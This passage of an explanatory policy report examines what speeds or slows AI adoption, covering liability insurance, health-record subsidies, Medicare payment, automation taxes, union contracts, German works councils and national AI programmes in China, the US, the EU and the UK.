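In the hospital example, expected liability is $50,000 a year because, on average, the hospital loses $500,000 in one year out of ten and nothing in the other nine. A large hospital can absorb a $500,000 loss, but a small clinic might close. If an insurer covers the risk for $70 per patient, the gain from the software falls from $190.50 to $170.50, and many managers would accept the lower gain to avoid the large loss.

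Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they did not mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude these losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion that covers claims arising from almost any use of AI and is intended for policies such as those covering directors and professional errors.

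One reason for insurers to be cautious is that AI losses can occur all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals like the one above, each with a 10% chance of a $500,000 claim in a given year. It expects 100 claims a year, or $50 million. If the claims are independent, the total will be between about $40 million and $60 million in most years. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single flaw causes every claim, the insurer pays, on average, nothing in nine years out of ten and $500 million in the other. The average annual loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital. Sharing one system among many firms greatly lowers its cost but also makes it harder to insure.

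Other insurers are selling policies to fill the gap. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. For example, a policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in July 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard. If such policies spread, a firm may have to pass an insurer's tests before it can take the financial risk of letting a system act alone, even where no regulator requires testing. But insurers have few past claims to base prices on, so early premiums will be partly guesswork.

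Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, used a simulation to estimate how far insurance would speed up adoption. It contained 300 imaginary firms, four AI suppliers, four private insurers and a backstop fund. A language model made each firm's decisions over 300 simulated days. The losses were based on tests in which an AI agent did office tasks, such as tidying files and drafting emails, while a program checked for mistakes.

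| Average of three runs | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 84.38% | 74.97% |
| Bankrupt firms | 1.33 | 4.33 |

The gap in adoption averaged between 26 and 30 percentage points over each whole run but was 9.4 points at the end, so insurance mainly led the simulated firms to adopt sooner. They paid $7.8 million in premiums and received $4.7 million in claims.

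The result depends heavily on how the researchers built the simulation. Uninsured losses make the simulated firms and their neighbours more fearful, and claim payments reduce that fear, so insurance was likely to raise adoption. The simulation also leaves out changes in moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. Yuan and colleagues cite better evidence for the general mechanism from a field experiment in Ghana, where farmers with rainfall insurance invested more in risky production. That experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't measure its size for AI.

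### The American subsidy for electronic health records

Governments can also raise P directly. The largest well-studied case is the US Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009, under which the government paid hospitals and doctors to use electronic records. Hospitals had received about $21 billion by the time Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha evaluated the programme, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

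Adler-Milstein and Jha used surveys from 2008 to 2015 to compare hospitals that could get the money with hospitals that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The table shows how many percentage points adoption rose each year.

| Hospitals | Before the payments | After the payments began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

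If eligible hospitals would have sped up adoption as much as the others without the subsidy, the subsidy added the difference between the two groups' changes. That difference was 7.9 percentage points a year, according to Healthcare Innovation's report on the *Health Affairs* study, slightly more than the rounded figures in the table imply.

That assumption is doubtful. The ineligible hospitals were near the bottom of the logistic curve, while the eligible ones were already climbing it, so adoption would probably have sped up more among eligible hospitals than ineligible ones even without the money.

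*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) found a smaller effect. Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, and the paper estimated that it would have reached 67% without the subsidy. Hospitals counted as adopters if they had either of two advanced functions, electronic notes by doctors or electronic ordering of drugs and tests (The Incidental Economist, *What did the HITECH Act do?*).

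By this estimate, about a third of the growth came from the subsidy. Because the government also paid hospitals that would have bought the systems anyway, each extra adoption cost $48 million. Dranove and colleagues estimated that adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 without the payments. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives almost the same date. Its growth rate is 0.26 a year without the subsidy and 0.43 with it, and at the lower rate adoption takes 1.9 years to rise from 67% to 77%.

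This estimate is more useful for a long-range forecast because it shows what would have happened without the subsidy. But it stops in 2011, the year the payments began, so it mostly captures hospitals that bought early because they expected the payments. The later study covers the main years of the programme and may include slower hospitals that would otherwise have waited much longer. Together, the studies provide good evidence that the subsidy sped up adoption, but much weaker evidence that it increased the share of hospitals that would eventually adopt.

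Many doctors disliked the systems that hospitals bought with the subsidy. Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that Adler-Milstein conceded the subsidy "may not feel like money well spent right now", though she expected that to change within a decade. Marlow concluded in *Should Government Subsidize Electronic Health Records?* that the programme had largely failed to encourage innovation and efficiency. Hospitals received the money for using certified systems in prescribed ways by a deadline, so they had good reason to buy existing products. An AI subsidy with similar conditions could leave many hospitals with products that meet the criteria but are out of date within two years.

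Adler-Milstein's longer view also has some merit. Hospitals that still kept records on paper could not use software that predicts sepsis or drafts a doctor's notes. Neither evaluation put a value on this later benefit of digital records.

### How Medicare pays for AI tools

Medicare pays a hospital a single sum for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and the severity of the illness, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. A hospital that uses AI during the stay normally gets nothing extra, so it gains only if the software lowers the hospital's own costs, for example by shortening the stay. If the software prevents an illness three years later, the savings go to Medicare, even though the hospital paid for the software.

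Some new and expensive technologies qualify for a temporary add-on payment. In 2020 Viz.ai's stroke software became the first AI program to qualify, at up to $1,040 per patient. The rule for the 2027 fiscal year ends an easier route to these payments, according to the *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers. New AI tools for inpatients will therefore depend even more on savings.

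Outpatient departments can bill for some AI analyses separately, as in the heart-scan example. Medicare has struggled to set the rates because it built its payment system around staff time, equipment and supplies, whereas most of an algorithm's cost comes from developing it. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) adds that suppliers may charge by subscription or by use, and per-use fees give them an incentive to encourage unnecessary analyses.

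In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare proposed its first standard payment structure for AI diagnostic software, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. The plan creates a category called "Software as a Medical Service", with 36 billing codes for analyses of the eyes, heart, brain and other organs. Of these, 21 that Medicare already pays for separately would move to temporary payment groups at about their 2026 rates. Some others would stay partly "packaged", meaning that Medicare often counts them as part of another service and pays nothing extra. Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes the plan as a step towards a consistent method. Medicare completed its 2027 outpatient rule in early November, according to Muoio's (2026) *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals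 little relief on 340B*. The final terms for software may differ from the July proposal.

Payment rules influence which kinds of AI hospitals buy. Paying separately for each AI analysis favours software that adds a billable one, even if it saves nobody any work. If hospitals receive a single payment per stay, they have more reason to buy software that cuts costs, whether or not it makes patients healthier. Medicare is testing a third method, ACCESS, for chronic illness. Providers receive regular payments for technology-supported care, but get the full amount only if patients reach measurable health goals. This method comes closest to paying for what patients want, and it would have avoided some of the problems with electronic records. However, it works only for conditions where progress is easy to measure, and providers may prefer patients who are likely to improve anyway.

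### Do taxes favour machines over workers?

A firm that replaces an employee with software also changes its tax bill. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated effective tax rates, which combine the taxes on each kind of income and account for deductions.

| What the government taxes | Effective rate |
|---|---|
| Labour | 25.5–33.5% |
| Software and equipment, 2000 | About 20% |
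| Software and equipment, 2010s | 10% |
| Software and equipment, after the 2017 tax reform | 5% |

More generous depreciation rules, which let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit sooner, accounted for about half of the fall in the tax rate on software and equipment. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%.

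An invented example shows why low taxes on machines might lead to too much automation. An employer pays $10 for a task: $2.85 in tax and $7.15 to the worker. A machine could do the task for $9.50, with hardly any tax, so the employer would save 50 cents. But if the worker finds no other job and values the time spent on the task at close to $7.15, the economy has spent $9.50 to replace labor that cost about $7.15. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such cases "so-so automation", because they displace workers while barely raising productivity.

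If lawmakers can't change the general rates, the paper recommends an automation tax of about 10%, which would stop firms from automating any task where the saving is smaller than that. Under this tax, the insurance office would still use AI for simple claims if checks were quick, because the system would cut the cost of a claim from $10 to $4.75. If checks were slow, the cost would fall only to $9.75, and the clerk would keep the task.

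US policy has since moved the other way. The 2017 reform let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment at once (bonus depreciation), but the deductible share began to shrink in 2023. In July 2025 Congress restored the full deduction and made it permanent for equipment and off-the-shelf software bought after 19 January 2025. It also let firms immediately deduct domestic research costs again, including software development. The paper's 5% is therefore a better guide to today's tax on equipment than its 10%.

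Deducting the full price immediately makes a modest difference to a single purchase. On $1 million of servers, an immediate deduction at the 21% corporate tax rate is worth $210,000. Spread evenly over five years, the deduction would be worth about $191,000 today at a 5% interest rate, a difference of 1.9% of the price. A firm that rents AI by subscription gains nothing from immediate deduction, because it could always deduct the fee straight away, as it does wages. It does avoid payroll tax, which adds 7.65% to most American wages. Depreciation rules therefore matter more to robot buyers and data centre owners than to an office that pays for a chatbot.

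Critics think that the paper underestimates what machines do for workers. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that a cashier replaced by a self-checkout can do something more productive. The economics writer Noah Smith also opposed taxes on automation in *Taxing Robots Won't Help Workers or Create Jobs*. The usual argument for low taxes on capital is that investors respond strongly to taxes, so higher rates would leave the economy with fewer useful machines. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that capital and labour respond about equally to taxes, according to BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology*.

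Some of the evidence that Acemoglu and colleagues cite supports the critics. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties whose industries benefited more or less from bonus depreciation. Investment rose 3.3% and employment 2% in counties at the 75th percentile of benefit, relative to those at the 25th, while wages did not change. If the tax break mainly helped firms replace people, employment should have fallen. However, the comparison can't detect jobs that moved from one county to another, and it covers all equipment, most of which does not automate anything.

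Because of this mixture, Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish an automation tax from a tax on capital in general. They would combine a 12.9% automation tax with a slightly lower capital tax, so that firms invest more in tasks that machines already do well. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* instead emphasises their simpler proposal, a cut in bonus depreciation, which needs no new tax but also raises the cost of machines that help workers. A true automation tax would require officials to decide whether each system replaces people or assists them. That may be possible for an industrial robot. But one office might use an AI subscription to help a clerk write letters while another uses the same subscription to replace its clerk, and officials could not tell the two uses apart from the invoice or the software.

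## How do unions, works councils and labour law shape the form of adoption?

An employer may need the consent of the people who will work with an AI system, even if the system is legal, insured and profitable. In the United States workers usually give that consent through a union contract, and in Germany they often give it through a works council, a committee that employees elect at their workplace.

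### Four powers over a new system

Suppose the insurance office wants AI to settle simple claims overnight. If its clerks can block the system, adoption stops until they agree or somebody overrules them. If they can bargain over its terms, the office may get the system some months later, with a promise of no redundancies or a clerk reviewing every refusal. A right to be informed delays the system by perhaps a few weeks, and clerks may spot a fault before customers do. A right to share the gains changes how much the owners and the clerks want the system, but doesn't alter the system itself.

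The method of sharing matters a great deal. Suppose the system costs $1 million and saves $1.3 million over its life. If the staff receive 30% of the savings, the owners keep $910,000 and won't buy it. If the staff receive 30% of what remains after the cost, they get $90,000, the owners clear $210,000, and the purchase goes ahead. When workers take a fraction φ of the savings V, owners will spend I on a system only if

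(1 − φ) × V > I

Owners then reject every $1 million system that would save less than $1.43 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is the main theoretical reason to think worker power slows investment. Sharing only V − I, the savings minus the investment, avoids the problem. But a union may negotiate after the firm has spent the money, and owners who expect that will invest less from the start.

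### The screenwriters' contracts of 2023 and 2026

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, won its first AI terms in September 2023 after a 148-day strike. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists them. AI-generated text doesn't count as "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated script must disclose this and treat the writer as the script's first author, so it can't pay the writer only the rewrite fee. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but no studio can require them to.

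These terms leave studios free to use AI while removing one reason to do so. If an AI draft halves the time it takes to write a screenplay, the writer gets the same fee for less work, and the studio gains only if the script is better or arrives sooner. The contract therefore affects how studios adopt AI more than how fast they do. Studios also agreed to discuss their AI plans with the union, which has met every major studio individually, according to its magazine, Written By.

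The 2026 contract, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, keeps all of this and adds a rule on training data. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union in writing. According to the WGA's summary, the union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The rule does not guarantee writers a share of the money.

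Writers approved their contract on 24 April (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Actors ratified theirs in June, and their leaders say its terms protect them from synthetic performers.

The effect of the writers' terms would be hard to measure, because the number of writing jobs has fallen as the industry has shrunk, regardless of how studios use AI. Studios also have another reason to keep writers, since American copyright law doesn't protect a text without a human author.

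### The East Coast dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it settled with the port employers' alliance, USMX, and members ratified the contract in February 2025. Top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63 over six years, according to Fortune (2025). The contract text from USMX contains all four powers.

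| Power | Main terms, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|
| Block | No fully automated terminals or container-handling equipment, meaning "devoid of human interaction"; no remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes; no AI for clerical work |
| Bargain | No new technology without agreement on staffing, or else binding arbitration |
| Be informed | Written notice before a purchase; independent audits on request; a penalty of $10,000 a day for violations |
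| Share the gains | Royalties on each ton of containerised cargo that union members did not pack or unpack |

The right to bargain can delay the introduction of a yard crane but can't block it permanently. Local negotiators have 120 days, a joint committee has another 30, and the dispute must then go to arbitration within 30 days. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days after the hearings end. The process therefore takes at most about seven months plus the hearings, which is short compared with the decades a crane may last.

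The staffing rule probably matters more. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where cranes travel part of their path unaided and workers lift and place containers by video. One worker can therefore handle several cranes. The new contract requires at least one operator for each newly installed yard crane whenever a terminal is serving ships and trucks at once. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 such cranes. If one person could run four of them (a hypothetical ratio), the port would need nine operators per shift without the rule and 36 with it. The rule allows the technology but removes much of the wage saving. The contract also commits both sides to using technology that helps an operator work faster, so employers still have a reason to buy it.

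The royalties date from 1960, when containers began to replace loading by hand. Two of them, at $1 a ton each, supplement dockworkers' wages, and two more, at $1 and $1.50 a ton, pay for health care. Under the previous contract, employers kept half of the wage royalties above a certain tonnage, but now they must pay in full. The charge depends on cargo and doesn't rise when a terminal buys a crane, so it largely avoids the hold-up problem. Dockworkers even gain if faster cranes attract more ships. But shippers bear some of the cost and could send their cargo elsewhere.

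West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, accepted the employers' right to automate container handling in 2008 in return for the work of maintaining the new machines, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019). Driverless trucks and cranes now run a container terminal in Long Beach.

Unions and employers disagree about how automation affected jobs at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The ILA's president showed dockworkers a video that put the loss at about 600 jobs, according to S&P Global. A 2022 study for the West Coast union by the Economic Roundtable, a research group, put it at 572 a year. A study for the employers that year, by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, found that paid hours had grown faster at the two automated terminals than at the others. Both could be right, because an automated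 terminal may use less labour per container and still need more hours if it takes cargo from its neighbours.

### Are automated ports more productive?

Port employers say that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that had been limited to 775,000 containers and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. This example, which comes from the employers themselves, suggests that a port short of land can stack more containers, but not that it handles each one faster or with less labour.

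Broader comparisons are less favourable to automation. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in "Container Port Automation" (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. In 2018 McKinsey reported that automation had cut ports' operating expenses by 15 to 35% but lowered productivity by 7 to 15%.

These findings weaken the claim that the ILA's ban on full automation makes East Coast ports slow. The ban may still have a cost, because automation can lower operating expenses even when it doesn't make a port faster. Ports also tend to automate where wages are high or land is scarce, so simply comparing automated ports with others can't show what automation would do in Savannah or Houston. The equipment has also improved since 2021.

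### What a German works council can demand

In Germany, employees can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Councils represent about 40% of the workforce, mostly in larger workplaces. Their strongest right over technology is in section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, which includes most workplace software that logs who did what. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so the council can insist on a compromise but can't refuse for ever.

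Since 2021 the employer has also had to consult the council about planned uses of AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess them. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises companies to find out early whether they must involve the council. Because negotiating separately over every new tool could be slow, the CHRO Association's guide for employers, *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), recommends agreements that cover categories of use instead of named products. A firm with such an agreement can replace one model with another without negotiating again.

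Much everyday use of AI falls outside these rights. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not see what they did there. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that more than half of employees in Germany use AI at work, mostly without their employer having introduced it. Works councils have more influence when a firm connects AI to its own records and redesigns jobs around it.

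### Works councils and industrial robots

The best evidence on whether works councils slow adoption concerns robots rather than AI. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) compares the effect of robots in German plants with and without a works council. It matches 8,823 production workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with 8,898 similar workers at plants without robots. The workers in each pair had the same industry and type of occupation, and either both had a works council or neither did.

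They found no systematic difference in how likely plants with and without councils were to adopt robots, but the consequences for workers differed:

- In plants with councils, robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer. Plants without councils showed no such effect.
- Workers with routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more with a council than without one, mainly because they avoided pay cuts.
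- Workers aged 55 and over were about 2 points more likely to have a job anywhere in the years that followed.

Works councils made workers more likely to stay only where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, firms kept their workers with or without a council. Plants with councils also hired fewer people around the time they adopted robots, so existing staff may have benefited partly at the expense of outsiders.

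A second comparison covered fewer than 300 plants that had adopted robots. During adoption, the share of workers in training was 14.5 percentage points higher in plants with councils than in those without. Productivity in plants with councils was about 12% higher before adoption and 30% higher afterwards. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils make it costly to replace people, so managers choose only robots that bring large enough gains. That would screen out the "so-so automation" that Acemoglu and Restrepo criticise. But the researchers say this comparison does not identify causes. The productivity gap also widened by less than the standard error of the first estimate, so the change could be chance.

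In plants with councils, the share of robots behind safety fences was also 17 percentage points higher than in plants without councils. These robots are powerful and usually more productive. The plants with councils seemed to have fewer of the cheap collaborative robots that work most closely with people. So the councils may have led to better automation, but not necessarily to machines that assist workers.

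### Robots and jobs in 402 German regions

A study of single plants misses jobs that appear or disappear elsewhere. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, covered 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. Nobody had counted the robots in each region, so they predicted the increase from each region's mix of industries:

predicted new robots per worker = Σ (industry's share of local workers × industry's new robots per worker nationally)

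The sum (Σ) covers 25 industries. If a fifth of a region's workers made cars, and carmakers installed 100 robots per thousand workers, cars alone would contribute 20 robots per thousand workers to the region's total. The average region's total was 4.6 per thousand. German industries might install robots because demand for their products is changing, which would also affect jobs. The researchers therefore used robot installations in the same industries in other rich countries to help isolate the part of the increase that came from technology.

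Each robot displaced about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs offset the loss. Robots also made factory workers more likely to stay at their original plant, and three-quarters of that effect came from workers who changed occupations there. More than half of the loss in manufacturing came from young people who never got a factory job.

Dauth and colleagues then split the regions by union membership. The table shows how one more robot per thousand workers changed manufacturing employment, in percentage points.

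| Effect on manufacturing employment | High union membership | Low union membership |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who stayed at their original plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Young people entering the labour market | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| All manufacturing employment | −0.26 | −0.75 |

The estimated loss was almost three times as large in regions where unions were weak, but the standard error for those regions is 0.54, so the data are too imprecise to establish a difference. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that the regions may also differ in other ways.

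American evidence suggests the opposite for young workers. The economist Leon Huetsch compared local labour markets since 1980. Among workers exposed to automation, he found that unionisation was associated with larger losses of pay and jobs for the young relative to the old, and with a faster fall in employment overall. He argues that when layoffs are costly, firms shrink by not hiring, and they start before they install the machines. German and American unions bargain under very different rules, so both results could be correct.

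### Laws on automated management and AI layoffs

Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, so most depend on legislation for any say over AI at work. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

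The EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions since February 2025. Its requirement that employers inform staff before using a high-risk system has been postponed to December 2027. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to apply the Platform Work Directive, which requires a person, not an algorithm, to decide whether to suspend or dismiss platform workers such as delivery riders.

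To count AI layoffs, New York State added a question in March 2025 to the form that employers file before mass layoffs, asking whether automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported that no company had ticked the box by early 2026, though Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those filing. This fits the surveys in which few firms report job cuts from AI, but companies have little to gain from ticking the box and may fear bad publicity.

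These laws are too new for their effect on adoption to be clear, but an older one shows how weak a duty to disclose can be. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools and to notify applicants. In "Null Compliance" (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, the researchers could not tell how many had broken the law and how many had nothing to report.

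### Does worker power delay gains or improve them?

People who think worker power delays gains can point to the hold-up problem and to the ILA's ban on AI in clerical work, which applies even where the software would be cheaper and more accurate. They can also cite a 2004 review of American data by the economist Barry Hirsch, which concluded that unionised companies tend to invest less in equipment and research than similar companies without unions. If cheaper shipping or faster insurance claims would benefit millions of customers, a few thousand employees can cause large losses for everyone else by delaying them.

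German evidence is less favourable to that view. In "Labor in the Boardroom" (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a reform that ended workers' right to a third of board seats, but only in stock corporations founded after August 1994. Slightly older companies kept their worker directors, which makes the comparison unusually clean. These older companies invested more in equipment and buildings. But worker directors hold a minority of seats and do not set pay, so the result may not apply to a union that can shut a port.

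The opposing view is that workers know where a system will fail and cooperate more if they trust the terms on which it is introduced. Epic's sepsis software might have done less harm if nurses and doctors had tested it first. Heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that German employees' acceptance of AI often depends on the works council's involvement. But this doesn't prove that consultation improves AI, because good managers may be more likely both to consult the council and to choose useful software.

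In Germany, workers' rights to information and negotiation, with a deadline and somebody to settle disputes, have not visibly slowed the adoption of robots, and they seem to protect existing employees. Outright bans in labour contracts stop the uses they name for as long as the contract lasts. Nobody has yet shown that either these rights or bans lead firms to choose AI that assists people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project that runs until September 2028, will study this question in German firms by combining company records with new surveys of employers.

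## Can national policy on skills, standards and access speed adoption across industries?

Governments can support AI adoption in many industries at once by training workers, promoting technical standards that every industry uses, and helping firms get models and advice. Much of the case for doing so comes from the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained a lasting economic lead by using new technologies widely rather than by inventing them first.

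### Ding's argument and the American machine-tool case

An older theory attributes the rise of great powers to their dominance of a few fast-growing industries. Ding puts more weight on how many industries use a general-purpose technology. A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. If an industry that makes up 4% of the economy doubles its productivity, national productivity rises by about 4%, whereas a tool that makes 70% of the economy 10% more productive raises it by 7%.

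In the late 19th century, German companies dominated the new chemical industry, but American productivity grew faster. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. American manufacturers first used them to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

The United States also trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. From 1862, the Morrill Act gave states federal land to pay for colleges that taught agriculture and engineering. Shared standards made these engineers' skills more useful. In 1864 the toolmaker William Sellers proposed a uniform screw thread, which the US Navy and major railways later adopted. A workshop could then buy bolts from one supplier and nuts from another, and an engineer who changed employers already knew the system.

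For AI, Ding's theory implies that a country needs many people who can connect a model to a factory's records and test the results, more than it needs a few extra researchers. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to train such people. Most firms reach AI models through cloud computing, which is also more common in the United States. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 60% in the United States and 28% in China.

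In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) accept that earlier writers neglected diffusion but question how far Ding's theory can guide policy. Daniel Drezner objects that one can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that the gains arrive long after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance which kinds of training work. Ding replies that the form of training has changed, from evening lectures for British mechanics to computer science degrees, while its purpose has stayed the same. His answer is reasonable as history, but a minister could not use it to decide which courses to fund.

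Another reviewer, David Kang, disputes Ding's use of Japan. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan's economy never overtook America's. Kang thinks Japan had too few people. With about half the American population, it would have needed twice the American output per person to match the size of the American economy. Ding answers that he is interested in productivity as well as size, and that Japan's GDP reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China today. Even so, Japan's failure to become the largest economy is weak evidence for a theory of diffusion, because population alone could explain it.

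Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since growing industries hire engineers, which encourages colleges to train more. In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said he was explaining only how technology contributed to Britain's rise if it was the driving force, not giving a complete explanation of that rise.

### Four national programmes

China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have plans to spread AI, but they rely on different instruments.

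| Programme | Main instruments | Money | Adoption or training target | Reported by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, "AI Plus" (August 2025) | Direction to officials, pilot bases, public purchasing, shared data | No overall budget | 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030; an "intelligent society" by 2035 | Over 80% in "key industries"; over 30% of larger manufacturers |
| US, AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Fewer rules, supervised trials, standards, training | No dedicated adoption fund | None for businesses | Firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under a year |
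| EU, Apply AI (October 2025) | Funding calls, advice hubs, test facilities | About €1 billion | 75% of firms using AI, cloud or data analytics by 2030 (set earlier) | Dozens of funding calls |
| UK, several measures | Short courses, advice, grants | £100 million for BridgeAI, one of the programmes | AI training for 10 million workers by 2030 | Over 1 million courses by January 2026 |

None of the results in the last column measures a programme's effect, because many firms would have adopted AI anyway. The American plan, for example, applied to the whole country at once, so there is no group of similar firms outside it for comparison.

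European figures show how fast adoption can rise without a new programme. Science|Business' *AI in Science strategy will bring “structure” to spending* gives the share of European businesses using AI as 13.5% when the Commission launched Apply AI. That figure comes from the 2024 survey of firms with at least ten employees by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The 2025 survey found 20%, and it also covered use before the strategy existed. If every firm eventually adopts AI, these results imply a logistic growth rate of 0.47 a year, close to the 0.50 for American firms. At that rate, 72% of European firms would use AI in 2030. The EU could therefore reach its 75% target, which also counts cloud and data analytics, even if Apply AI had no effect.

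The €1 billion is also small, at about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 33 million businesses, though officials will concentrate it on selected projects. techUK's *European Commission unveils AI strategies* notes that the money comes mainly from existing EU programmes and that the Commission hopes governments and companies will add more. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* lists a network of AI-powered screening centres among the initiatives so far.

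The American plan proposes more than 90 actions, many about data centres and exports rather than adoption. Under the plan, the national standards institute would bring companies together to develop standards for AI in fields such as health care and farming, and would measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. These two measures are close to what Ding recommends, though their effect depends on agencies having the staff and money to carry them out.

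Britain's training target is a weak measure of skill, because some of the courses take less than 20 minutes and one person can take several. A short course may teach a clerk to write a better prompt, but it won't teach anyone to connect a model to a claims database. Discounts alone may not attract small firms either. In 2022 the government offered them up to £5,000 off approved software through Help to Grow: Digital, which it expected up to 100,000 firms to use. So few did that it closed the scheme in February 2023.

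### How "AI Plus" is supposed to work

China's State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, wants AI used in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It promises government funding, purchasing, long-term investment ("patient capital"), AI training and more tolerance for failed experiments. It also calls for national pilot bases, where firms can test AI for their industry before paying for it themselves. More than 30 now exist, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). One in Jinan is developing 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software.

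Plans like this work differently from an American spending law. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan describes them as "call and response", in which Beijing announces a priority and local officials who want promotion look for something to fund. After an earlier AI plan in 2017, one police bureau bought person-tracking software and a Nanjing development zone put 8 billion yuan into a venture fund. Many such projects waste money, but Sheehan, who closely followed the 2015 "Internet Plus" campaign and the 2017 plan, believes both had a real effect.

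He doubts the method will work as well this time. Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales, and private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, adds that AI needs longer-term funding than the payment and delivery apps of the 2010s did. Those apps already worked and mostly needed users, whereas a hospital may need years to fit AI into its routines.

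Sheehan also gives reasons for optimism. Richer cities such as Shenzhen still have money, Chinese robot makers work close to their factory customers, and a clear signal from Beijing lets officials experiment with less fear of punishment. He disagrees with Ding's view that China is bad at spreading technology, and thinks the country may adopt AI faster than the United States. If it does, he would credit economic recovery, better technology and persistent entrepreneurs more than the plan.

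### What China's "penetration" target counts

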